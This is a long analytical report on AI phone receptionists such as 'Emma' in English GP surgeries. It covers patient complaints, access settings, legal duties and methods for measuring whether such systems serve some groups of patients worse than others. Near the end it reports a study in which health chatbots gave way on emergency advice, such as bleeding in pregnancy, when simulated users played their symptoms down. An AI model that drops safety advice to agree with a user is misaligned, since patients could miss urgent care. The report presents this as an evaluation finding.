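One surgery introduced Emma, an AI phone receptionist, because it was losing receptionists faster than it could replace them. Some patients couldn't use Emma, so they went to the surgery before it opened at eight and took the same-day appointments while other patients were still answering Emma's questions on the phone. When those callers finished, there were no appointments left. The callers complained of queue jumping, and Healthwatch Doncaster thought the complaint had some merit.

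Patients blamed the receptionists, who had not chosen the system and couldn't fix it, and aggression towards them rose sharply. The surgery then stopped booking same-day appointments in person. This was meant to be fair, but it removed the only option for people who couldn't manage the phone. The surgery has since switched Emma off but still can't keep its staff.

In the invented clinic described earlier, people who couldn't finish a conversation lost out. At this surgery, people who finished also lost out, because the desk that served as the human fallback was faster than the phone and drew on the same appointments. A review of their calls might have found nothing wrong. Reserving some same-day appointments for phone requests might have eased the conflict without closing the desk.

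Going to the desk also works only for people who can travel. GB News' *GPs found to have 'forced elderly to book appointments online'* describes a survey of 926 older people by Re-engage, a charity that works on loneliness. One respondent, aged nearly 95, had no internet and found the phone lines always full. "They say come to the surgery, but I cannot get there," she said.

### Why some surgeries kept it

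Other surgeries had different results. In *Dear AI EMMA -You're fired!*, the technology journalist Rory Cellan-Jones tells the story of one of them, Gordon House in West London, which he visited as a patient with his own complaints about Emma.

| Surgery | Situation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First surgery that Healthwatch Doncaster followed | Patients' top complaint was that they couldn't get through by phone | Still uses its system, which is going well |
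| Surgery with the queue at the door | Couldn't recruit or keep receptionists | Switched Emma off |
| Barnsley surgery | Has run a system longer than any other that Healthwatch Doncaster found | Kept it after a difficult start |
| Sheffield surgery | The system didn't work for its patients | Switched it off |
| Gordon House | 350 to 400 calls a day; lost five of six new receptionists | Gave notice to end the contract |

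In Barnsley, staff morale "went through the floor" at first and the local accent caused problems. Early on, the practice manager wanted to stop, but after six months she said she would do it again.

Healthwatch Doncaster concluded that the outcome depended largely on how well each surgery set up and ran its system. Someone has to read what the system produces, spot mistakes, ask the supplier for changes and check that they worked, which Healthwatch Doncaster considers a full-time job. The surgeries that did well had assigned someone to this job, unlike those where patients were still struggling after six months.

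This is plausible, but a handful of surgeries can't show how much was due to the set-up and how much to the patients. A surgery with many older patients might have struggled however well it was run. Gordon House is a partial counterexample, because it still gave up after speaking to large practices that had done well with Emma, testing the system on a trial phone number and training its staff.

The work also makes the system expensive. One practice manager said she could employ a full-time member of staff for the same money, and would prefer to. If a surgery also needed a full-time person to look after the system, it would be paying for about two employees. That would be a quarter of the reception team at one surgery, which has eight receptionists for more than 16,600 patients. A surgery that adopts Emma because it can't find staff may therefore be the least able to make it work. The two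 surgeries that discussed costs hadn't cut any reception posts, whereas the neurology practice in Florida estimated large savings on labour.

Emma did solve one problem at Gordon House. About 25 people used to ring at exactly eight o'clock, and each call took about five minutes. The surgery would have needed nine receptionists to answer them all within the government's ten-minute limit. Emma answered every call at once, and the receptionists could start the day with written requests.

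But the requests were often poor. Emma once recorded a patient called Peter as "Pizza". If someone said "I need medication", Emma didn't ask which one, so a receptionist had to contact the patient. A service might count such a call as complete even though the surgery had to make another one. Patients also learned that they could reach a receptionist by repeating that they didn't want to talk to Emma. As more of them did so, the phone queue came back.

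Many patients prefer these systems. Younger people in particular told Healthwatch Doncaster that they liked avoiding the queue and the eight o'clock rush. One woman said she would rather not talk to anybody, as long as a real person saw and dealt with her request. According to Digital Watch's *AI receptionist begins work at UK GP surgery*, doctors at a practice in North Lincolnshire say that Emma, the AI receptionist, helps them identify the most urgent patients and that they contact most patients within hours. Some patients there reported mistakes with their dates of birth.

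### What stops callers

The most common complaint to Healthwatch Doncaster was that Emma couldn't understand Yorkshire accents. One patient couldn't get her answers understood in four separate calls. *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the manager of Healthwatch Rotherham, who said that accents vary a lot across South Yorkshire and that the system can't always tell what people want. The NatWest test described earlier included too few Yorkshire speakers to check this.

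When Emma doesn't understand a word, it may ask the caller to spell it, sometimes with the phonetic alphabet ("M for Mike"). This is a good safety precaution because a misheard medicine name could lead to the wrong drug. But most people can't spell their medicines, and few know the phonetic alphabet. Callers with strong accents or names that are uncommon in English are the most likely to be asked to do this.

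A woman recovering from a stroke had fragmented speech. The stroke had also affected her right side, so she could hold the phone with only one hand and needed the speaker. Emma, the surgery's AI receptionist, asked her not to use it. After several failed attempts to book an appointment, she moved to another practice, and the surgery later withdrew the system, according to The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea*. Testing the system with recordings of slurred speech would not have revealed the speakerphone problem.

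Older patients also said they didn't know what Emma was asking or why, and several feared that a wrong answer would cut them off. Healthwatch Rotherham's *You said, we did July 2026* (2026) includes a complaint that the AI receptionist excludes someone's elderly mother because she doesn't know how to use it. A short explanation at the start of the call might help her more than better speech recognition would.

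People elsewhere in England have made similar complaints about other products. Healthwatch England's *AI in NHS care* reviewed the comments about AI that the public sent in during 2025. A person registered as blind said some chatbots don't work with screen readers. Another, with learning difficulties and speech problems, couldn't get an AI system to take a prescription order.

### The settings that decide who reaches a person

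Healthwatch Doncaster was surprised to find that many of these problems came from settings that surgeries could change. Some surgeries had left a setting as it was because nobody knew they could change it.

The most useful setting is a list of phone numbers; calls from these numbers always go straight to a member of staff. Surgeries call it the bypass list, the VIP list or the vulnerable patients list. Patients or their relatives can ask for the patient to be added, but almost no patients know the list exists. Some vulnerable patients or their relatives complained because nobody had told them the patient was already on it. Some surgeries accept requests only by email or online form, so patients have to use a digital system to avoid the AI receptionist.

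A list based on phone numbers would presumably also miss a patient who calls from someone else's phone. It has to be kept up to date, because a patient who had no trouble with the phone last year may since have had a stroke.

Surgeries also choose how many times callers must ask for a person before Emma transfers them. Some clinicians think once should be enough. The number matters most to callers whose speech Emma often fails to recognise. If a surgery requires three requests, and Emma recognises 95% of one caller's requests but only half of another's, the first caller will need to ask about three times on average and the second six times. With only one request required, the averages fall to about one and two. Many callers won't know that they have to repeat themselves and may give up after the first refusal.

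A surgery can also choose phrases that trigger an immediate transfer, such as asking for reception, needing a follow-up appointment or returning the surgery's call. This helps people with a simple reason to speak to staff, but only if Emma recognises the words. If the supplier offered it, a rule that transferred callers after Emma had twice failed to understand their answers would help more of the people who are stuck.

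Making it easier to reach a person may lengthen the queue for staff, as Gordon House found. A surgery with too few receptionists therefore has a reason to make transfers difficult. The bypass list avoids some of this conflict by giving priority to people who are unlikely to manage otherwise, but only if the surgery identifies them.

Some systems answer a call by texting a link, which people without a smartphone or the internet can't use. Suppliers told Healthwatch Doncaster that callers who say they have neither aren't automatically put through to a person, though a surgery can arrange this. Most surgeries hadn't thought to check. *It shouldn't be this hard* (2026), by the RCGP and the Patients Association, cites an estimate that nearly 8 million people in the UK lack the digital skills to use online services fully.

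The language setting has the greatest potential to widen access. AI receptionists can talk with a patient in another language and give the doctor an account in English. The patient then hears any safety advice in her own language and doesn't need a relative to ring for her. A relative may get details wrong, or may be the person she least wants to tell. Healthwatch Doncaster called this the biggest opportunity it had found, but nobody at one surgery knew whether anyone had ever used it.

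In Healthwatch Rotherham's *You said, we did August 2026* (2026), a man says that his wife, who speaks Urdu and no English, rang their GP and couldn't reach a receptionist. The AI receptionist, Emma, told her that it was available only in English. When he rang himself, Emma said it knew that he spoke Urdu and found English difficult, but that it could currently speak only English. The software had apparently identified the problem but could not solve it or pass the call on. QuantumLoopAI says that Emma supports 17 languages, while its marketplace listing gives 11, perhaps because one figure is older. Both figures describe the product as sold, and a surgery may have turned on only one language.

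### Failed calls that count as answered

The woman told to go to A&E had first tried an app, which offered her an appointment a week away. She needed to see someone that day, so she rang the surgery. The system kept repeating itself and couldn't understand her. She was in serious pain and ended up in tears. She hung up after the advice about A&E, and the surgery's reports show the call as answered.

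Emma answers every call immediately, so a surgery that measures only waiting times and answered calls will always appear to be doing well. Text chats can have the same problem. A patient told Healthwatch England that a WhatsApp booking system gave her no option to say what she needed and then closed her request as "actioned".

National figures may miss these calls. GP practices have to supply data on eight measures of their phone service, but *Virtual (AI) Receptionist Solutions*, NHS England's advice to practices, warns that a practice and its phone company may no longer be able to see total call volumes once another supplier's agent handles the calls. It tells practices to get assurances about this before they go ahead.

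Patients who leave a surgery are also missing from its complaint figures. Healthwatch Doncaster heard from patients who had changed surgery because they no longer believed they could reach their doctor. A surgery could ask patients why they are leaving, or check whether more patients leave after it installs the system.

### How much complaints can show

Complaints are good evidence of how people fail to get through. A researcher who tested only speech recognition might never think of the speakerphone, the queue at the door or the online form for joining the bypass list. One well-described case is enough to show that such a failure can happen, and it often suggests how to fix it.

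Complaints are poor evidence of how often people have problems with AI phone receptionists. Healthwatch Doncaster notes that people tend to get in touch when something has gone wrong. It says each problem in its report was raised by more than one person, at more than one surgery, but it gives no totals. Ten complaints could mean that 50 people had a problem if one in five complains, or 1,000 if one in a hundred does.

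The people who have the most difficulty may also be the least likely to complain. The Urdu speaker's husband wrote for her, and someone else spoke up for the elderly mother. If a patient has nobody to do this, their problems may never appear in the complaints. Complaints therefore probably understate the share of patients who have problems in this respect, but also overstate it because satisfied patients stay silent. Nobody can tell from the complaints which effect is larger.

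News coverage can make a few cases look like many. Landymore and The Next Web both quote the same patient, who "ended up just hanging up and not bothering to try and book an appointment". The surgery that withdrew its system after the stroke patient left may be one of the surgeries in Healthwatch Doncaster's report, so it is uncertain how many surgeries have stopped using these systems.

According to The Next Web, QuantumLoopAI defends Emma by saying that it is trained on many accents and dialects, that callers can request a human at any time, and that over 90% of patients report an improvement. But how soon a caller reaches a human depends on the surgery's settings. The 90% figure is hard to interpret without knowing who answered and what they compared Emma with. If the company asked only people who had finished a call, it left out those who gave up. Even if the figure is right for all patients,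 the complaints could also be accurate, because up to 1,660 patients at a surgery with 16,600 might see no improvement.

### Duties in England

The Equality Act 2010 requires services in Great Britain to make reasonable adjustments when their way of working puts disabled people at a substantial disadvantage. Services have to plan for disabled people's needs rather than wait for a complaint. What counts as reasonable depends partly on cost and practicality. Adding a phone number to an existing list costs very little, so a surgery would find it hard to justify refusing to do this for a patient with slurred speech.

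*Make GP Bookings Accessible*, from the stammering charity STAMMA, reports a 2023 poll of more than 6,000 UK adults in which 1.8% said they stammer. At that rate, a surgery with 10,000 adult patients would have about 180 who stammer. One person told the charity that automated lines cut them off for speaking too slowly and that they had given up trying. This person's account concerns automated phone lines in general, not Emma.

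The Accessible Information Standard is more specific. Since 2016 it has required NHS and social care services to identify, record, flag, share and meet the communication needs of people with a disability, impairment or sensory loss. A 2025 revision added a sixth step, reviewing those needs, according to Healthwatch Warwickshire's *What's new in the updated Accessible Information Standard 2025?* (2025). That step suits someone like the stroke patient, whose needs had changed.

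Services must have "due regard" to the Accessible Information Standard but don't yet have to meet it in full, according to Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *The updated Accessible Information Standard is now available* (2025). Its legal force is therefore weaker than The Next Web suggests by describing it as an obligation. NHS England planned to put the case for a fully mandatory standard to ministers in 2026, according to Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *Latest updates on the Accessible Information Standard* (2025).

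Another standard concerns digital flags that show which adjustments a disabled patient needs. GP practices and other primary care providers had to be ready to share this information by 30 September 2026, according to Patient.info's *375*. A flag in the medical record doesn't help if Emma answers the call before anyone sees it. But a surgery could use its flags to fill the bypass list, so that patients wouldn't have to find out about the list and ask to be added.

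None of this helps the Urdu speaker much, because the Accessible Information Standard doesn't cover people whose only difficulty is that they don't speak English. The Equality Act doesn't protect language as such either, but an English-only phone line might still count as indirect race discrimination if it put people of a particular national origin at a disadvantage and the surgery couldn't justify it. NHS England addresses her situation more directly. It advises keeping other routes open for people with language barriers, disabilities or low digital confidence, and using virtual receptionists to add to existing routes rather than replace them.

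That advice leaves the decision to each practice. GP surgeries are independent businesses, and the local NHS body, called an integrated care board, can't order them to adopt Emma or switch it off. The contract gives NHS England more control over phone equipment than over how easily a caller can reach a person. It requires practices to buy phone systems from approved suppliers when their current phone contracts end, but most virtual receptionists come from other companies.

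NHS England expects practices to offer patients several ways to make contact. Materials for its *General Practice Inclusive Access Routes* pilot told patients that they could phone, visit or use an online form. According to Pulse, NHS England said all-day online access would bring "parity" with telephone and walk-in access. The surgery that stopped same-day booking at its desk moved away from that aim.

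Surgeries also have a legal duty to involve patients in changes like this, and Healthwatch Doncaster says that telling them after the decision doesn't meet it. Neither of the first two surgeries it followed had asked patients. Its guide tells surgeries to consult patients first. A notice in the waiting room won't reach those who only phone. The guide also tells surgeries to ask suppliers how the system handles local accents and to count the people who give up afterwards.

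### American and European rules

US law deals with language more directly. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination by health providers that receive federal money. Under rules issued in 2024, these providers must take reasonable steps to give people with limited English meaningful access and must communicate effectively with disabled patients. A qualified human translator must review machine translation when accuracy is essential. This isn't practical during a live conversation, so a clinic might have to limit a translating voice agent to wording a translator has already approved, or bring in an interpreter.

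The 2024 rules also cover software that supports clinical decisions. Providers must make reasonable efforts to find out whether such a tool uses characteristics like race, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. This part of the rules would probably cover a triage chatbot, but might not cover an agent that only records a name and a reason for calling. The duties on language and disability would still apply to that agent.

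The EU's AI Act also treats systems differently depending on what they decide. It classes emergency patient triage systems as high-risk, along with systems that public authorities use to judge whether people qualify for essential benefits. High-risk systems carry duties on testing, logging and human oversight. An ordinary booking line doesn't carry these duties, even if it is a caller's only way to reach a doctor. The duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. The Act doesn't apply to surgeries in England.

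Healthwatch England wants the NHS to keep enough administrative staff so that a person is always involved in booking and managing appointments. Existing law offers less protection. Data protection law in the EU and the UK gives people a right to human intervention when software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. This could help someone whose benefit claim a chatbot rejects. It probably doesn't cover Emma, which passes requests to staff who then decide. If a caller hangs up before leaving a request, there is no decision she could ask a person to review.

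## How to measure whether a gatekeeper serves groups unequally

To work out what share of its patients fail to get through, a surgery has to know how many people needed it, including those who never rang. It can't get that number from complaints or a log of answered calls.

### Counting the people who needed the service

Sometimes a service already knows how many people need it. A benefit agency knows whose claims are due for renewal this month, and a clinic knows who is due a blood test. If 500 patients with a recorded hearing loss are due a test and 310 have had one six weeks later, their served share is 62%, whichever route they used. Lists like these are the best place to start, but they cover only needs that the service can predict, so they leave out someone who wakes up with a numb hand.

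For unexpected needs, the service has to estimate, and every source has its own bias.

| Source | How to use it | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Registers, such as a patient list with disability flags | Count the group's members and apply a typical rate of need for their age | People who never registered, or whose condition nobody recorded |
| Surveys | Ask a random sample whether they needed the service last month and what happened | People who find a questionnaire as hard as a chatbot |
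| Past use | Take last year's contacts from each group | People whom the old phone line also shut out |

Low response rates can make a survey estimate very uncertain. Winder (2024) sent questionnaires about help with online services to 12,822 patients at English GP practices, and only 23.8% replied. Respondents aged 85 or over were far less likely to have had help than those in their late fifties, but the oldest patients who found forms difficult probably didn't reply.

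Suppose a clinic has 2,000 patients in a group, and its log shows that 220 of them rang last month. The clinic surveys the group, 24% reply, and one in five of those say they needed an appointment that month. If that holds for the whole group, 400 people needed one and 55% of them rang. If 30% of the people who didn't reply needed one, the total is about 550 and 40% of them rang. The clinic should report both percentages, because it can't tell which is closer to the truth.

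### What to count between the first call and the outcome

The basic measures are the shares of each group who start an interaction, finish it and get what they need. These shares should be based on the number of people, not calls. Matching calls to patient records works better than matching phone numbers, because matching by number counts a family that shares a phone as one caller.

Counting repeat contacts captures patient effort that the first call alone doesn't show. In *Telephone triage for management of same-day consultation requests in general practice*, Campbell, Fletcher and colleagues (2014) tested triage by people, not chatbots. They randomly assigned 42 practices to phone triage by a GP, phone triage by a nurse with software, or usual care, then counted every contact patients had over 28 days, including visits to walk-in centres and A&E. Patients averaged 1.91 contacts with usual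 care, 2.65 with GP triage and 2.81 with nurse triage. Only 12% of nurse-triage patients had just one contact, according to *Process evaluation for complex interventions in health services research*.

More contacts don't always mean that access failed. A triage call followed by an appointment is two planned contacts, and costs in the trial were about £75 per patient in all three groups. So a service should count planned follow-ups separately from calls people make because an earlier attempt didn't work.

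Callers who asked for a person and callers who reached one need to be counted separately. Otherwise, a surgery that makes callers ask three times before transferring them will record few transfers and may conclude that few people wanted one. People who arrive by other routes also need to be counted. If 50 fewer people from a group get through by phone and 50 more come to the desk, the share of the group served stays the same, but its members have had to make more effort to get the same appointments.

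A measure of the work it takes to get past a gatekeeper should count all the time a person spends on it, from the first attempt until the service accepts the request. Someone who makes three failed calls of four minutes each and then travels 40 minutes by bus has spent 52 minutes, although the average call in the log is four minutes. The time spent by the slowest tenth of each group is worth reporting as well as the group's average.

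Errors in routing need separate figures for under-triage and for its opposite, over-triage, which wastes appointments but is less dangerous. In *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026), an invented example shows how to report under-triage by group:

| Group | Needed urgent care | Sent to urgent care | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, least deprived | 200 | 180 | 90% |
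| White, most deprived | 180 | 150 | 83% |
| Minority ethnicity, least deprived | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Minority ethnicity, most deprived | 80 | 55 | 69% |

Alamoudi and colleagues suggest investigating when the gap between any two groups exceeds five percentage points or any group falls below 80%. This system fails both tests, although its overall rate of 83% would pass the second. Looking at ethnicity or deprivation alone would also hide how badly the last group does.

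The five-point rule will raise many false alarms when groups are small. With 80 urgent cases in each of two groups and a true rate of 85% in both, chance alone would produce a gap of more than five points about a third of the time. The true rate behind the 69% in the table could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 78%. Alamoudi and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the uncertainty with each rate.

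It is also hard to know who needed urgent care. A&E visits within two days are easy to count, but the count leaves out people who stayed at home because the chatbot told them to. Clinicians can find some of these cases by reviewing a random sample of requests that the system rated not urgent, along with some unfinished conversations.

The last measure is whether, in the weeks that followed, the person saw a doctor, received the benefit or was diagnosed too late. Campbell and colleagues waited about 12 weeks before reading patients' notes so that letters about care elsewhere had time to arrive. A service that checks after a week will miss some of that care and may overestimate how many people went without help.

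### Following up people who gave up

Most patient surveys go to people who got through. Newbould, Abel and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of telephone first approach to demand management in English general practice*, studied practices where patients had to speak to a GP by phone before they could book a visit. Their own questionnaire went to 1,873 patients who had spoken to a GP by phone, so it missed those who had hung up before reaching one. The 837 who replied were fairly evenly split between preferring the new system, preferring the old one and not minding.

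A service can reach such people by drawing a random sample of unfinished conversations each month. Staff should check the records first, because some callers will have booked another way, then ring the rest within a day or two, trying at different times and using an interpreter where necessary. People who can't use the phone should get a letter or text instead. It is enough to ask what the person needed, whether they got it, and how. Anyone with an urgent problem should get help during the call. Staff shouldn't leave details on voicemail, because a violent partner might hear them.

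Some people won't answer. Suppose staff try to reach 200 people who gave up, speak to 120, and learn that 48 of them (40%) got help elsewhere. If none of the other 80 got help, the share among all 200 is 24%, and if all of them did, it is 64%. Reaching more of those 80 would narrow the range more than enlarging the sample would.

This method also misses people who never started a conversation and callers who withheld their number. A clinic can find some of them by phoning a random sample from its patient list, or by having interpreters and local charities ask their clients the same three questions.

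### Ways to introduce a system and learn from it

Alamoudi and colleagues cite a review of 22 studies of AI triage, none of which used real patient data from general practice. A service about to install a chatbot or voice agent can help fill this gap by how it introduces the system.

A phone system can randomly send half of all callers to the agent and half to staff. The two halves will then have about the same needs, so the service can compare them without knowing how many people needed help. The system should assign each person only once, so that callers who redial stay in the same half. This design can't measure the effect on people who have heard about the agent and stopped calling.

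The two halves also compete for the same staff and appointments. When the agent takes half the calls, the queue for staff gets shorter, so callers in the staff half do better than they would have without the agent. If people who give up on the agent go to the front desk and take the same-day appointments, callers in the staff half do worse, which makes the agent look better than it is.

Assigning whole sites, as Campbell and colleagues did, avoids most of this problem but requires many sites. In their trial, 12 practices withdrew after assignment, and the researchers had to replace them with similar ones. The researchers also advised receptionists to leave out patients who couldn't speak English or had difficulty communicating by phone. A trial of access has to include those patients, though leaving them out may be reasonable in a trial of workload.

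A service that has decided to install a system everywhere can do so in random order. *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* reports a trial that did this with software that identifies patients at high risk of an unplanned hospital admission. The researchers put 32 practices into 11 clusters and randomly chose the order in which the clusters got the software. Every practice started without it, and more of them had it each month. Comparing practices that had the software with those still waiting at the same time separates its effect from that of winter flu or rising demand. The NHS App tool could be rolled out in the same way.

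Monthly steps may be too short for a voice agent, though, because they would mostly measure early problems like those at the Barnsley surgery. Also, only 32 of the 77 practices invited to the software trial took part, and those keen enough to volunteer may get better results than the rest would.

When a system is already in place, researchers can compare changes at the sites that adopted it with changes at similar sites that didn't. Newbould and colleagues compared about 147 practices that had adopted the phone-first system with a random tenth of other English practices. The companies selling it claimed large benefits, and NHS England had repeated a claim that it was associated with 20% lower use of emergency departments. They found that emergency visits didn't change at first but later grew 2% a year more slowly, and that hospital admissions rose 2%. Patients' ratings of how soon they were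 seen or spoken to improved by 20 points out of 100. The design's weakness is that a practice that adopts a new system may be changing other things at the same time.

Results also varied widely between practices. Some had about twice as many consultations as before, while others had a lower workload overall. Good results at one practice are therefore a poor guide to results at another.

### Why everyone assigned must stay in the analysis

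In every design, the analysis has to include everyone assigned to the system, even people who hung up at the greeting. Researchers call this "intention to treat". In the invented two-group clinic, comparing only the people who finished would have missed the harm to group B. Sites that stop using the system also have to be included. Newbould and colleagues' analysis included practices that had dropped the phone-first system, because leaving them out would have limited it to the successes.

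The analysis also has to cover every route into the service. *Choreographing Triage* describes NHS practices that sort requests digitally. The most inclusive one kept its phone and desk open, but as demand rose, patients who used the digital route got more efficient care and more continuity than those who phoned or came in. At the South Yorkshire surgery with the queue at the door, patients who came to the desk had the advantage instead. An evaluation that followed only the chatbot's users would have missed the harm at both practices.

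### How many people a test needs

Suppose a clinic wants to know whether a voice agent lowers a group's completion rate from 60% to 50%. By convention, the test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two completion rates, the number of people needed in each arm is about:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

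The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With 0.6 and 0.5, the formula gives about 385 people per arm, all of whom must belong to the group in question. If the group makes up 5% of callers, the clinic needs about 7,700 callers per arm, or 15,400 altogether. Gordon House gets 350 to 400 calls a day, so it would need at least eight weeks to reach that number, and longer once repeat calls are excluded.

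A trial with only 385 callers per arm would include about 19 people from the group in each arm. It could show that the average caller does well but provide almost no information about the group. Smaller effects are much harder to detect. Detecting a fall from 60% to 55% takes about 1,530 people from the group per arm, which requires 30,600 callers per arm.

Assigning whole sites increases the required sample size again, because patients at the same surgery have similar experiences. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of people per site and *ρ* measures how alike they are. Campbell and colleagues planned for a *ρ* of 0.05. At that value, with 20 people from the group at each surgery, the sample must be 1.95 times as large, so each arm needs about 750 people from the group, from 38 surgeries.

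Few clinics could do this alone, but a national service could. A clinic that already knows who belongs to the group can save effort by including all of them and only a fraction of everyone else. A clinic that still can't do it alone should publish its results with their uncertainty so that others can pool them. It shouldn't report "no difference between groups" if its test had little chance of finding one.

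### How the choice of measure changes the verdict

Even with perfect data, people could still disagree about whether a system is fair. Suppose a chatbot raises the share of people in need who get served from 65% to 83% in group A and from 55% to 60% in group B. Both groups gain, but the gap between them grows from 10 to 23 percentage points. The table compares this result with other invented arrangements, all with 1,000 people in need in each group.

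| Arrangement | A served | B served | Gap in points | Worse-off group | Total served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staffed phone line | 65% | 55% | 10 | 55% | 1,200 |
| Chatbot and phone line | 83% | 60% | 23 | 60% | 1,430 |
| Chatbot, with staff helping B | 75% | 64% | 11 | 64% | 1,390 |
| Long paper form for everyone | 56% | 56% | 0 | 56% | 1,120 |
| Chatbot only | 95% | 49% | 46 | 49% | 1,440 |

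People who judge by the gap can argue that everyone pays for a public service and should have a similar chance of using it. A widening gap also suggests that something in the system's design puts one group at a disadvantage. But the paper form has the smallest gap because it serves group A so badly. With the form, 80 fewer people get what they need than did with the phone line.

Judging by the worse-off group avoids that result and ranks the arrangement with extra help higher. This measure makes sense if people in B have fewer other ways to get care, but it ignores everyone else. It ranks 62% in A and 61% in B above 83% and 60%, although that change helps 10 people in B and leaves 210 people in A worse off. The result also depends on how the groups are defined, since almost any group contains a smaller one that does worse.

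The argument for using total benefit is that a missed appointment matters equally whoever misses it. By this measure the chatbot alone is best, with ten more people served than when the phone line stays open. But B would be six points lower than it was with the phone line, and counting people gives a stroke the same weight as a sore throat. Giving urgent needs more weight would help with the second problem but not necessarily the first.

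If the share of any group that gets served falls below its old level, a clinic or benefit agency seems to have a good reason to pause the rollout. If both groups gain but the gap between them widens, the reason to pause is weaker, but the service should still look for what is holding B back. The total served can then help it choose among arrangements that leave nobody worse off than before. Others may weigh these measures differently, so the service should publish each group's figures, not just a single fairness score.

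### Missing data on disability and language

These comparisons are possible only if the service knows who belongs to which group. If a voice agent asks about disability at the end of a call, only people who finish will answer. It is better to ask at registration, or to use the communication needs that NHS services already have to record.

Records of which callers are disabled are incomplete, and the people in them may not be typical. Suppose disabled callers make up 10% of a clinic's callers and complete half their calls, while everyone else completes 90%. The clinic has recorded only half of the disabled callers, mostly those who had already asked for help, and they complete 65% of their calls. The unrecorded half complete 35%, but the clinic counts them as non-disabled. It would then measure a gap of 22 percentage points when the real gap is 40.

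Postcodes can serve as a proxy for deprivation, as they did in Campbell and colleagues' trial, but they can't identify the one person in a street who speaks no English. A speech system might guess from someone's voice that they have had a stroke, but storing that guess would create a health record without the person's knowledge, and the guess would be least reliable for the voices the system already handles badly.

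Collecting the data also has drawbacks. *Inequalities in general practice remote consultations*, a systematic review, looked for evidence on homeless people, vulnerable migrants, sex workers and Gypsy, Roma and Traveller communities, as well as on age, disability, language and education. Some of these people have good reason to fear being on a list. In a small practice, a table that combines language, disability and age can identify a single patient. Every extra question also makes intake longer.

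Asking for consent protects people but loses data. Campbell and colleagues had main results for 77% of their patients, and nearly all the rest hadn't agreed to a review of their notes. The trial of the risk software used anonymised routine records and didn't need individual consent. For regular monitoring, a trusted team could link call logs to health records, remove names, and publish only totals above a minimum size. A service can also ask what people need, such as an interpreter or more time to answer, instead of asking for a diagnosis. The answers are less sensitive, and staff can act on them.

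### What simulated users can test

Developers increasingly test chatbots with simulated users, which are language models playing the part of a patient or customer. These tests are cheap, and bad advice from the chatbot harms nobody. For example, *HoosierHelp* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from 3,971 real social services in Indiana, such as food banks and help with utility bills. Each simulated user had hidden needs and limits, such as being free only on Friday mornings. The chatbot had to ask about these, search the database and choose the right service. Seven language models each handled the same 240 conversations.

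| How the simulated user behaved | Average share with exactly the right services | Range across the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and direct | 75% | 56% to 85% |
| Impatient | 73% | 56% to 81% |
| Asked for something the agent couldn't do | 62% | 48% to 73% |
| Rambling | 58% | 44% to 67% |
| Contradicted themselves once | 26% | 10% to 50% |

The contradictory user would say, for instance, that Thursday morning was both possible and impossible, but would give the true answer if the agent asked. Most of the models rarely resolved the contradiction. They also did much worse when nothing matched the user's first choice and they had to ask whether another option would be acceptable. Both situations are common in real conversations, and a developer could test improvements in an afternoon. Newer models may already do better, and the strict scoring accepted only one answer even where several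 services might have helped.

The simulated impatient users complained about the questions but still answered them, so they did almost as well as the cooperative users. Because a real impatient caller can hang up, HoosierHelp can't be used to estimate how many callers would give up. Li, Sun and colleagues say that their simulation can't capture the full range of language needs, disability needs or trust, and that it shouldn't be used to certify a system as ready.

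Simulations can also find dangerous faults before patients encounter them. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested health chatbots on WhatsApp in India, Kenya and South Africa, using simulated users based on real conversations. The chatbots recognised emergencies at first but often backed down when the user played them down. One agreed that bleeding in pregnancy was usually not a problem if it had been light and stopped quickly. The Kenyan chatbot initially held to its advice in only two of nine such scenarios, but did so in all nine after repairs. Some failures came from the software around the model, which could end a conversation when a user said "thanks", before a safety concern was resolved.

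Each round of tests took a few hours, compared with an estimated several weeks by hand. The lead authors work for UserTrace, which offers the tool. The same language model played the users and judged the conversations, so it may have overlooked problems that a person would notice, though any faults it did find still count.

### Whether simulated users behave like people who struggle

Simulated users are usually too easy to deal with. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 451 people and 31 simulators the same customer-service tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was also three times as likely as people to be polite. Simulated users tended to give all their details at once, while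 a person might just say, "Hi, I need help with a return."

More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. When the researchers told one simulator to act more like the people in their data, some of its behaviors improved but its overall realism score fell.

Errors from testing with simulated users aren't equal across groups, which is a bigger problem for measuring access. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, chose 18 shopping tasks on which an agent had succeeded half the time, on average, with simulated users. With real Americans, it succeeded 50.6% of the time for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated average was almost right for the first group and about 11 points too high for the second. Among people aged 55 or over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the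 second rate comes from only 22 people. The study tested one agent, only in English, so the gaps may be different in a clinic.

Developers who rely on simulations can also fix the wrong problem. In a sample of failed conversations, Seshadri and colleagues blamed the agent alone for 49% of failures with simulated users but 24% with real ones. Real users more often misunderstood the task or did only part of it. A team that relied on simulations might keep improving the agent's actions when it needed to make the questions clearer.

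Tests with simulated patients can also misrepresent how people fare with medical chatbots. In a British experiment by Bean and colleagues, people using chatbots chose the right service less than 44% of the time. When simulated patients replaced them, using the same chatbots, the figure was 57%. The simulated patients were either always right or always wrong in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, while people's results varied much more.

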